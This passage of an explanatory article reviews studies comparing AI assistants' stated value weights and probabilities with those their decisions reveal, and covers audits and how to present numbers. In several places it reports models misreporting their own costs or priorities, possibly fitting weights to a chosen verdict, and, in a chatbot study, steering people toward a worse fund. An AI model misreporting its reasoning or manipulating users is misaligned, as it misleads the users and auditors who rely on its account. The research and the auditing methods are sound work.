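*Revealed weights* are the weights that best explain a model's actual choices over many cases, regardless of the weights it states. In the simplest case, a decision has two possible errors, and the only weight to find is how many times worse one error is than the other. As in the sufficiency test, a researcher collects the model's probabilities and treatment decisions for many patients in separate conversations, then looks for the ratio that best reproduces the decisions.

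For example, suppose an assistant says that a missed illness is nine times as bad as needless treatment, which puts its decision threshold at 10%. A researcher gives it 100 patients (the figures are illustrative):

| Stated risk of illness | Patients | Patients it would treat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0 |
| 15% | 20 | 1 |
| 25% | 20 | 10 |
| 35% | 20 | 19 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |

The advice switches at a risk of about 25%. Turning the threshold formula around gives the revealed ratio:

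M / F = (1 − p*) / p* = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

The assistant makes choices as if a missed illness were three times as bad as needless treatment, although it said nine times. A patient with a 15% risk who believed the stated ratio would expect the assistant to recommend treatment, but it tells 19 out of 20 patients at that risk to wait. The stated nine-to-one ratio correctly predicts 70 of the 100 decisions, while the three-to-one ratio inferred from the assistant's choices correctly predicts 88.

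Real choices seldom switch so neatly, so researchers fit a curve. With two options, it is

ln(P(treat) / (1 − P(treat))) = p × M − (1 − p) × F

The right-hand side is the expected loss from waiting minus the expected loss from treating. A program finds the M and F that make the observed choices most probable, here about 22.5 and 7.5. Only their ratio reflects the value weights. Doubling both numbers would make the advice switch more abruptly, but still at 25%.

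The same method works for several considerations at once. For a choice between options A and B, the curve becomes

ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …

Each d is how much better A is than B on one consideration, and each b is that consideration's revealed weight. The constant b₀ measures any tendency to choose whichever option comes first.

### Reported and revealed error costs

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the same four models and four diagnosis tasks as in their tests of stated probabilities. Because the models could also defer, the researchers estimated the cost of a deferral as well as the costs of a false alarm and a miss. They also asked each model to state these costs as numbers, once for the task in general and once for particular patients. The table gives the share of a model's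 decisions that each set of costs predicts.

| Model | Costs reported for the task | Costs reported for the patient | Revealed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

For all four models, the stated weight of a miss relative to a false alarm tended to be higher than the model's choices implied. A patient who read these weights would have expected more cautious advice than the model gave.

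The comparison favours the revealed costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions. A high score can also mean little. On the diabetes task, the costs GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning predicted none of its decisions, while its revealed costs predicted 98.6%, probably because it almost always deferred. A deferral cost near zero predicts that behaviour almost perfectly, while a substantial cost predicts none of it. For Llama, the revealed costs were barely more accurate than the reported ones, so no single set of costs describes its choices well.

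A more serious problem is that the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be", not which costs the model was using. The general version asked this about a decision support system being designed. A doctor can believe that a missed illness should count ten times as much as a false alarm, and practise less cautiously than that, without misreporting anything. The results therefore show that the costs the models gave as appropriate differ from those implied by their decisions, but not how the models would answer if asked about the costs they use. This is still a warning for explicit recommendations, because an assistant required to state a cost ratio may well give the one that should apply in principle rather than the one its advice reflects.

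Random errors in the stated probabilities had little effect on the revealed costs. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. A consistent bias, such as always halving the risk, would distort the revealed costs much more.

### Telling a model which costs to use

If a model's own costs are unsuitable or unknown, a user can supply better ones. Yamin and colleagues gave the models several sets of costs and estimated the revealed costs again. The cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, but its ratio still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek's ratio moved the wrong way most often, and Llama's was the most likely to overshoot.

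They also predicted how much each model's decisions should improve if it adopted the new costs and kept its probabilities. These predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements. When the researchers used the costs each model had adopted instead of those in the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.91. So most of the shortfall came from models not fully adopting the costs they were given.

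When the prompt included a probability of illness, even one that the same model had stated in another conversation, the models deferred less often. They behaved as if deferring had become a worse option, although nothing in the prompt described how bad any outcome would be. Their choices also became much more consistent. When GPT-5 with high reasoning was given its own estimate, all its decisions fit a single set of value weights inferred from them.

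Writing numbers down can therefore change the advice as well as explain it. An assistant that would have told the 58-year-old man to see his doctor for more tests might, after writing "15%", tell him to take the drug, even though his health is the same. The second answer is easier to check because the choice follows from the number, but it doesn't necessarily show the reasons behind the first.

Newer models more closely follow instructions about how bad each kind of error is. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, each at three levels of reasoning, on 1,248 patient descriptions. One describes a 58-year-old male former smoker who has passed red urine once, without pain, and feels fine. The models estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, answered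 whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately. The researchers then told them how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. At 10:1, a model should send anyone whose risk is above 1/11, or about 9%.

GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but too little, especially at the extremes. Stating the threshold directly, as in "decide yes if the probability is at least 0.09", gave similar results.

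Without instructions, the revealed ratio varied a good deal between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A clinic that switches to a cheaper model, or turns off reasoning to get faster answers, may therefore change how cautious its advice is without intending to.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of clear emergencies to the emergency department, along with about 10% of patients who didn't need to go. Its underlying model was reportedly GPT-5-mini, which Yamin and colleagues found ranked patients by risk very well. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless visits. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been an unsuitable, unstated weighting of missed emergencies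 against needless visits. It can't be the whole problem, because ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than it could have caught using GPT-5-mini's probabilities, at the same rate of needless visits.

The triage results are more encouraging than the diagnosis results, partly because the models are newer and perhaps also because they had only two options. But Yamin and colleagues didn't ask the triage models to state their own cost ratios, so newer models may be good at following a ratio and still poor at reporting the one they use by default.

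### Reported and revealed priorities

Most personal choices involve several considerations, so an assistant has more weights to misreport. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on all four. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni estimated revealed weights from the choices on 400 problems and tested those weights on 100 new ones.

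The revealed weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the models were choosing systematically. The attribute a model named had the most influence, according to its revealed weights, in 61.0% of cases. Asking the model in a fresh conversation to score the importance of each attribute, which is close to asking for weights, gave a similar match rate of 61.3%. Reasoning before answering improved the match for three of the four model families and worsened it for the fourth.

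Many of the mismatches were close calls. Models named the wrong attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two had the most similar influence, compared with 11% where one attribute clearly dominated. The remaining mismatches were real errors. In 314 cases where the named and revealed attributes differed, Freedman and Toni deleted each in turn from the description of the options. Deleting the revealed attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the named one. The models were small and the options artificial, so an assistant built on a leading model may do better with real jobs or hotels.

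An assistant's reasons can also differ from one run to the next. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's runs disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. For the woman choosing a job, it might be whether the city firm would let her work from home. They found that the cruxes a model named in advance had little relation to those that emerged over many runs, and they conclude that high-stakes decisions require many runs. The weights an assistant states in one answer may therefore not apply to its other answers to the same question.

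### Training models to report their weights

These mismatches might mean that models have no access to their own weights, or only that nobody has trained models to report them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by giving models weights that the models could not have guessed. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of decision, such as Macbeth, who was buying a flat. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices that followed those weights. The weights never appeared in the training data, and because they were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

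The researchers then asked the models for the weights in new conversations, so they couldn't work them out from choices they had just made. The reported weights correlated with the revealed ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were close to zero. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights had not been in those examples. At a correlation of 0.5, the reported weights put two randomly chosen attributes in the same order as the revealed weights about two times in three. At 0.75, they do so about three times in four.

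The training also improved the models' reports of weights that the researchers had not trained into them. For 100 new characters, the models used whatever preferences they already associated with such a person. The correlation between reported and revealed weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

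Researchers disagree about whether this is introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for it. The report must depend on something inside the model that an observer could not infer from the prompt, and the model must represent its own processing, not just produce a correct sentence about it. They re-examined other experiments on introspection and found simpler explanations for the results. In one type of experiment, models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity, but a basic classifier that saw only the input did at least as well. In another, models had to notice when researchers tampered with their internal activity, but the models often mistook an ordinary instruction in the prompt for tampering.

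Singh and colleagues consider the experiment with random weights much better controlled, and accept that the models could not have guessed the answers from the prompt. They doubt that it meets the second condition, because training on Macbeth's choices may have given the model a stored fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which it looks up when asked. They also point out that fine-tuning shows what developers can teach a model to report, and that models without that training may not be able to report as much. Plunkett and colleagues themselves leave open whether the models were introspecting.

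In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on characters' choices but never on reports of the weights behind them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights revealed by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with the revealed ones. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to report its weights accurately without being trained to do so, but well after it had learned to choose.

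They then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their weights. In each model they measured how far the same components drove both the choices and the reports, on a scale where 1 means a complete match. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This suggests that accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices, not on a separately memorised description. It doesn't show that a model observes its own decision being made, so the second condition of Singh and colleagues remains unmet. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so a score can't establish whether a particular model's reports draw on those preferences. Atkinson and colleagues raise the possibility of a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are accurate but don't come from the process they describe.

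The woman choosing a job doesn't need to know whether her assistant is introspecting, as long as the weights it states match the ones that guide its advice. Whether it is introspecting matters more when a developer retrains it. At step 1,000 of training, Qwen3-32B had largely taken on new preferences but could not yet describe them. Similarly, an assistant could start to favour higher-paid jobs after an update but keep telling users it gives salary and free time equal weight.

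### An audit in five steps

Since a model's account of its weights may be wrong, someone has to check it against the advice. The woman can do this for her three job offers:

1. **Record the stated numbers.** She saves the weights, the ranges they apply to, the scores and the verdict.
2. **Recompute the verdict.** She has already confirmed that the university scores highest. If the assistant had recommended the city firm, it would have contradicted its own numbers, and she could stop there.
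3. **Vary the case.** In a new conversation, she lowers the university's salary to $63,000 and doesn't mention any weights. With the weights from step 1, the city firm now wins by 50 to 43, so the recommendation should change. She also lists the original jobs in a different order, which should change nothing.
4. **Change a weight.** She asks the assistant to count salary at 60% and the other two at 20% each. It should now recommend the city firm, by 60 to 53.
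5. **Compare stated and revealed weights.** She describes two jobs that differ only in pay and travel. One is 15 minutes away. The other is an hour away and pays more. By the stated weights, the longer journey is worth taking for anything above $10,800 a year. She tries differences of $5,000, $8,000, $14,000 and $17,000 in separate conversations. If the assistant still prefers the nearer job at $14,000, it is giving the commute more weight than it said.

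The fourth step tests something different from the other four, because an assistant may follow any weights a user gives it and still misreport the ones it uses when she gives none. The gap between following and reporting costs in the diagnosis tasks suggests this. The user should ask each question two or three times, since an answer that changes between identical runs is little evidence of the assistant's weights. She should also turn off the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, if it has one.

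Any user can do steps 1, 2 and 4, and can do small versions of steps 3 and 5 in an evening. Estimating all of a model's weights takes far more choices. Plunkett and colleagues used at least 50 for each kind of decision, and Freedman and Toni collected 4,800 responses for each model setting and subject. An outside auditor can collect that many through a company's paid interface, without seeing inside the model. Fees for the study of diagnosis costs were about $10,000, and the work required an ordinary computer. Yamin and colleagues have published the code and data from the triage study, and the code can analyse other decisions that involve a probability and a choice.

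The auditor should report the share of decisions that the stated weights and the revealed weights each predict. For Llama, using the costs it reported for particular patients, the gap was one percentage point, which gives no reason to prefer the revealed weights. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a gap of 58 points, so its stated weights do not explain its advice. No one should rely on the weights unless both sets predict a reasonably high share of decisions.

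Only someone with access to a model's internal activity can check whether its choices and reports come from the same components, and only the developer can train a commercial model to report its value weights better. Outsiders may also lack access to the product they want to audit. When Yamin and colleagues studied triage, the tested version of ChatGPT Health was no longer available and OpenAI had not disclosed the product's instructions, so they used GPT-5-mini as a stand-in. Developers could solve this by keeping old versions available to auditors. They should also repeat the audit for each new model and reasoning level, since the default value weights can change with either.

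### Computing the verdict in the open

Using ordinary code to compute the verdict from the stated numbers, as in DeLLMa and IDEA, avoids most of these difficulties. The advice is then based on those numbers by design, and users can check the calculation without knowing whether the numbers describe the model's internal reasoning.

The triage study shows how a hospital could do this. Doctors choose a cost ratio, the model estimates each patient's probability of needing emergency care, and a program compares that probability with a threshold. The doctors can adjust the threshold to allow for poor calibration. Suppose they want a threshold of 9%, and 9% of the patients the model puts at 20% risk turn out to need emergency care. The program can then use 20% as its cut-off and make the right decisions even though the model's probabilities are wrong. But an explicit recommendation also shows the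 probability to the patient. A patient who read "20%" would be more frightened than necessary, so the assistant would have to correct the number before showing it.

Computing the verdict separately can also lose information. In the tests of stated probabilities, a model's own choice often helped predict the outcome even after researchers had accounted for its stated probability. An assistant could therefore record both its unaided recommendation and the computed one. If they differ, it should look for a consideration missing from the table before deciding which to give.

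For a decision like the woman's, which her own priorities should settle, open computation is better than asking the model to describe itself, because she can check the calculation but not the model's description. It also makes step 2 of the audit automatic and lets her change the result by editing the weights.

### Numbers chosen to fit a verdict

An assistant that shows its computation can still choose the verdict first and then pick weights that produce it. Suppose it already favours the city firm, perhaps because most career advice equates success with a higher salary. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the university scores 57 and the city firm 50. With weights of 55%, 27% and 18%, the city firm leads by 55 to 54. No weight differs by more than five percentage points, and the second set looks as reasonable as the first. The arithmetic is correct both times, so checking it would not reveal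 that the assistant had worked backwards.

Some evidence suggests that a model's verdict can shape the text around it, a concern summed up in the title of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a model settled on a move well before it announced one. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) uses data on coupons and groceries to compare the verdicts models give with and without writing reasons first. In one fine-tuned model, writing a few sentences of reasons pushed 87% of the decision probabilities below 2% or above 98%, while the probabilities without reasons were spread smoothly. The reasons tended to give a plausible account of how someone should decide, but often missed the pattern the model had learned from the data.

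Small models changed their stated probabilities when researchers told them the stakes. Larger models did too in the study of diagnosis costs, when Yamin and colleagues listed the costs of each error. Estimates typically differed by 9 to 11 percentage points when the plain question was repeated, and by 11 to 22 points between the plain question and the one that listed costs. For three of the four models, the estimates made with the costs listed also left out more of what the model's choices revealed about the patient.

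None of these experiments tests whether an assistant adjusts value weights to suit an option it already prefers. A researcher could test this by asking for weights in two sets of conversations. In the first, the model would see only the ranges: salaries from $62,000 to $80,000, journeys from 15 to 60 minutes, and holidays from 25 to 35 days. In the second, it would see the three jobs and recommend one before giving its weights. If the second set of weights favoured the recommended job more than the first set did, the model would be adjusting its weights to fit its recommendation.

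The first version is also a sensible precaution for an assistant. Swing weighting requires the range of each criterion but not the individual options, so the assistant can ask the woman for her weights, or propose a default, before it considers which job offers what. It can then score the jobs in a separate conversation and have a program calculate the weighted sum. If the weights are hers, the assistant can't adjust them to suit its verdict. It still chooses the criteria and scores the jobs, so she should check any score not based on a public figure, such as 80 out of 100 for "career prospects" at the city firm.

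## Presenting the numbers to the person who decides

Users can misunderstand a probability even when the assistant has estimated it well and based its recommendation on it. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight people who regularly used AI chatbots and showed them answers marked with a confidence percentage. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One woman thought a very confident chatbot must have double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

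### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how people read these words in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up its definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their estimates closer to those definitions.

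Official definitions also conflict. US intelligence agencies start "very likely" at 80%, so someone who has learned their scale will misread the climate panel's. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from evidence of how people interpret the words, and readers understood these better than the scales used by the climate panel and by American and British intelligence. Such a scale helps an organisation whose readers see the same words every week, but someone who asks an assistant about a biopsy today and a mortgage next month is unlikely to learn one. The assistant should therefore put a number beside the word, as in "unlikely, about 15%".

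The same word can also mean different things depending on the subject. Ulmer and colleagues report that people take a word to mean a higher probability when the event is common, so "a chance of rain" may sound more probable than "a chance of an earthquake". Speakers also hedge to be polite. A patient who hears "it's possibly a tumour" can't tell whether the doctor is unsure or breaking bad news gently.

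Numbers can mislead too, and their format can affect decisions. In an experiment by Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused. Of those told that the patient had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. Ellen Peters and colleagues found in *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006) that this kind of change in wording affected less numerate people much more than highly numerate ones.

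People interpret words for probability in even more ways than numbers, so replacing the numbers with words wouldn't solve this problem. An assistant can help a user who finds numbers difficult by giving fewer of them and keeping them in one format. For example, the figures in "15 in 100 without the drug and 12 in 100 with it" are easier to compare than those in "about 1 in 7 without the drug and 12% with it".

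### Numbers in national security decisions

If numbers make advice look more scientific than it is, people should be more willing to act on advice that includes them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, mostly senior military officers, and about 3,000 people recruited online. Participants read about proposals such as a hostage rescue, a drone strike, or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Half saw the risks in words and half saw percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

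Seeing numbers made people more cautious. Average support for acting fell by 0.45 points in the online group. Among the 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue, it fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 officials who read all three proposals, support for acting fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance, though they too became more willing to wait. People who saw numbers were also slightly more confident in their decisions, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, so there is no sign that the numbers had simply confused them.

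The details of the hostage proposal suggest why numbers might have this effect. In the version that was neither optimistic nor pessimistic, the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound, and special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there. Those phrases sound encouraging together. As percentages they were 65% and 80%, and multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

The hostages therefore had little better than an even chance, and if the raid failed their captors would almost certainly kill them. Readers can't work out a combined probability from words like "likely" and "very likely".

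The words may also have made the mission sound safer than the matching numbers did. The researchers replaced "unlikely" with 35% for the risk of harming civilians, but an earlier review they cite found that people typically read "unlikely" as about 16%. Some of the extra caution may therefore have come from learning that the risk was higher than the word suggested. That is a good reason to give numbers, but it obscures how much the numerical format itself contributed. Friedman and colleagues also leave open whether people weighed the risks more carefully or were just reluctant to act on numbers. Caution isn't always right, since delay can be fatal in a hostage rescue.

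In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who used words, and the gap among online participants was 11%. Those who used percentages also gave more extreme answers, which among officials averaged 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. Scoring words requires an assumption about what people meant by them, and under a different assumption the gap in Brier scores shrank to 6% for officials and 4% online.

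Most of the damage came from the worst estimators. In the better half of each group, the format made no significant difference, and numeracy didn't explain the gap. Training may help. In a later study of 1,894 officials, two minutes of training significantly improved performance (Friedman 2025, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*). So an assistant has good reason to show people numbers, but should be careful with people's own estimates. If the woman planning a café says she is 95% sure it will survive, the assistant could ask her to name two ways it might fail and then let her revise the figure.

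### Anchoring and exact figures

In an experiment from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. The number anchored their guesses even though it obviously had nothing to do with the question.

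An assistant's estimate is usually more relevant than a spin of a wheel, so a user who moves towards it may be behaving sensibly. If the assistant has records of thousands of cafés, the woman should let its 58% influence her. But if it proposes a value weight, such as 50% for salary, no records can show that the weight is right for her, because that depends only on how much she cares about salary. Anchoring on a default weight therefore gives her no information and may keep her from recognizing her own view.

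Exact figures also make an adviser seem more confident. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers judged answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, and thought the people who gave more exact answers were more confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a follow-up in which 163 people guessed the prices of goods. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as "$60" or "$63", then chose whose advice to get in later rounds, and preferred the people who gave exact prices.

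The two effects can reinforce each other. Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy (2008) found that people adjust less from an exact anchor than from a round one. But Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain that exactness influences listeners because they assume a cooperative person wouldn't say "63" without a reason, so it stops influencing them once they doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* makes a similar exception for precision that seems unwarranted.

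A language model can write "58.3%" as easily as "about 60%", so the precision of its figure doesn't show how much work went into the estimate. People who are used to human advisers may not realise this, because a person who says "58.3%" has probably calculated something.

Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022) that giving people more time reduced their anchoring on an AI's predictions. This is encouraging for decisions that can wait, including most decisions about jobs and preventive drugs.

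### Showing people how sure an AI is

In most user studies of AI uncertainty, participants see the model's confidence in its answer, not the probability of an outcome in their own lives. These studies still show how people respond when an AI expresses uncertainty as a number.

People trust AI answers too much when they can't see how confident the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, on questions chosen so that the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants read the model's explanation but didn't see its internal probability. They overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Long tables of probabilities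 and weights could likewise make people trust a recommendation more, even if the numbers are poor.

The researchers then varied the wording at the start of each explanation to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

However, a confidence display can have very little effect. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about caring for a plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Each answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, or nothing extra. Across all the confidence displays, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out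 of 5 when the chatbot expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence.

People who saw percentages trusted the chatbot least, and those who saw labels trusted it most, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages. These differences were small too, and they disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong, so lower trust wasn't necessarily bad. Each participant saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn how often this chatbot was right when it said 85%. Trust fell furthest when a confident answer turned out to be wrong. People react to each other similarly. Ulmer and colleagues note that confident speakers persuade at first but lose more credibility than those who hedged if they turn out to be wrong.

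More detailed displays of uncertainty don't reliably make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the model's answers. The other groups also saw its uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or each word, with uncertain words shaded red.

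- Word-by-word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both correct and incorrect answers.
- People who saw the uncertainty of each step searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% of those who saw only the answers. They also followed fewer links.
- Showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, or of each step, made people less confident in their own answers.
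- Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no significant difference.

The displays also differed in design, with a bar for the whole answer and a diagram for the steps, which may explain some of the results. But the fall in web searches suggests a risk with explicit recommendations, because reading a table that breaks advice into parts can make people feel they have checked the advice when they haven't.

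A warning helps most when it is attached to a recommendation that is likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged the moves of an AI that was following a person's instructions to assemble a puzzle. When they saw only the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the AI described each piece precisely and the researchers added an expression of doubt to moves they knew were wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. Expressions of doubt could do more harm than good when they were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to which moves were wrong. An assistant that adds "I may be mistaken" to everything, or to the wrong things, doesn't help the user decide what to check.

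Even a perfectly calibrated probability can be hard to use. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a game in which players guessed whether a card drawn from a pile of 65 was red or black. Each player saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's probability, and could then change the guess. The AI's probabilities were calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers controlled which cards players saw. In one group, when the AI gave two piles the same probability of red, players tended to see more red cards from the pile that contained fewer. The AI's number needed correcting in these cases, but players who relied on the cards they had seen would tend to correct it in the wrong direction.

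Players in that group who had guessed wrong at first were at least 15 percentage points less likely than those in the other groups to switch to the better colour. Adjusting the AI's probabilities to account for people's own confidence improved decisions by about two points. The study involved 703 people and a very simple game, but the difficulty is general. Suppose the assistant gives the woman planning a café an estimate of 58%, which already takes the busy street into account. If she raises it to 75% because the street is busy, she counts the street twice. The assistant can prevent this by telling her what its estimate includes.

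None of these experiments compared a round figure with an exact one, such as 85% with 84.7%, or showed people the value weights behind a piece of advice. They therefore don't show whether "salary counts for 50%" would anchor a user's priorities, or whether "47%" would do so more strongly.

### How far a chatbot can move a choice

Presentation matters more when the adviser has an interest in the result. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), from the University of Bayreuth, reports an experiment in which people chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. One fund charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For any given investment, one fund was certain to pay more, but it was hard to see which. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, with instructions to promote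 one of the funds.

When the chatbot promoted the better fund, it raised the share of people choosing that fund by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, it lowered that share by 29.3 points. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference. Human advisers who earned a commission changed that share by less than the bank's chatbot did, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one.

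The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments, including references to the fees, so an investor couldn't rely on the mere presence of reasons. A short calculation would have settled the question. Each payment is worth

(payment − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and takes 5% at the end, while fund B charges $4 and takes 3%. Index growth is the same for both, so the comparison can leave it out.

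| Monthly payment | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $94.05 | $93.12 |
| $200 | $189.05 | $190.12 |

Fund A is better for payments below $146.50, and fund B is better above that. An investor can verify this without a forecast or trust in the adviser, by checking the fees against the funds' own documents and doing the sum on a phone. The experiment didn't test whether people would use such a calculation. A dishonest chatbot could leave out a fee, but it would then have to make a false statement that someone could catch, which is riskier than choosing a flattering argument.

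### Asking for the user's view first

The simplest protection against anchoring is to ask people what they think before showing them any number. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The methods reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which is a problem for anyone selling an assistant.

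An assistant can also ask users for their reasons. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants in a simulated investment task. Participants built a portfolio from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old investor. RecommendAI suggested changes to the portfolio. ExtendAI asked participants to write down their plan and their reasons for it, then returned the text with its comments inserted in bold.

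ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, while RecommendAI took less effort and gave people more new ideas. The 21 participants split evenly on which they preferred. With so few people, the difference in results is only suggestive. An assistant could combine the two approaches by commenting on the user's plan first and then mentioning an option the user hadn't considered.

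For the café, the assistant might ask, "Before I give you my estimate, what would you say the chance is, and what is that based on?" If she says 80% and the assistant's estimate is 58%, they can discuss the difference. She may know that a large office is about to open across the road, or she may never have looked up how many cafés close. Asking before showing any default matters even more for value weights, because the assistant is trying to find out the user's own view.

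This takes time, so it isn't worth doing for a choice of printer. People's first numbers may also be overconfident, as the officials' were. The assistant should use these numbers to find disagreements, and shouldn't average them with its own estimate as if both rested on equal evidence.

### Ranges, frequencies and categories

Advisers sometimes avoid ranges because they fear looking incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, using statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. A numerical range reduced people's trust in the number and its source only slightly, while a vague statement that the number was uncertain reduced trust more. So "between 8% and 25%" is better than "about 15%, but this is uncertain".

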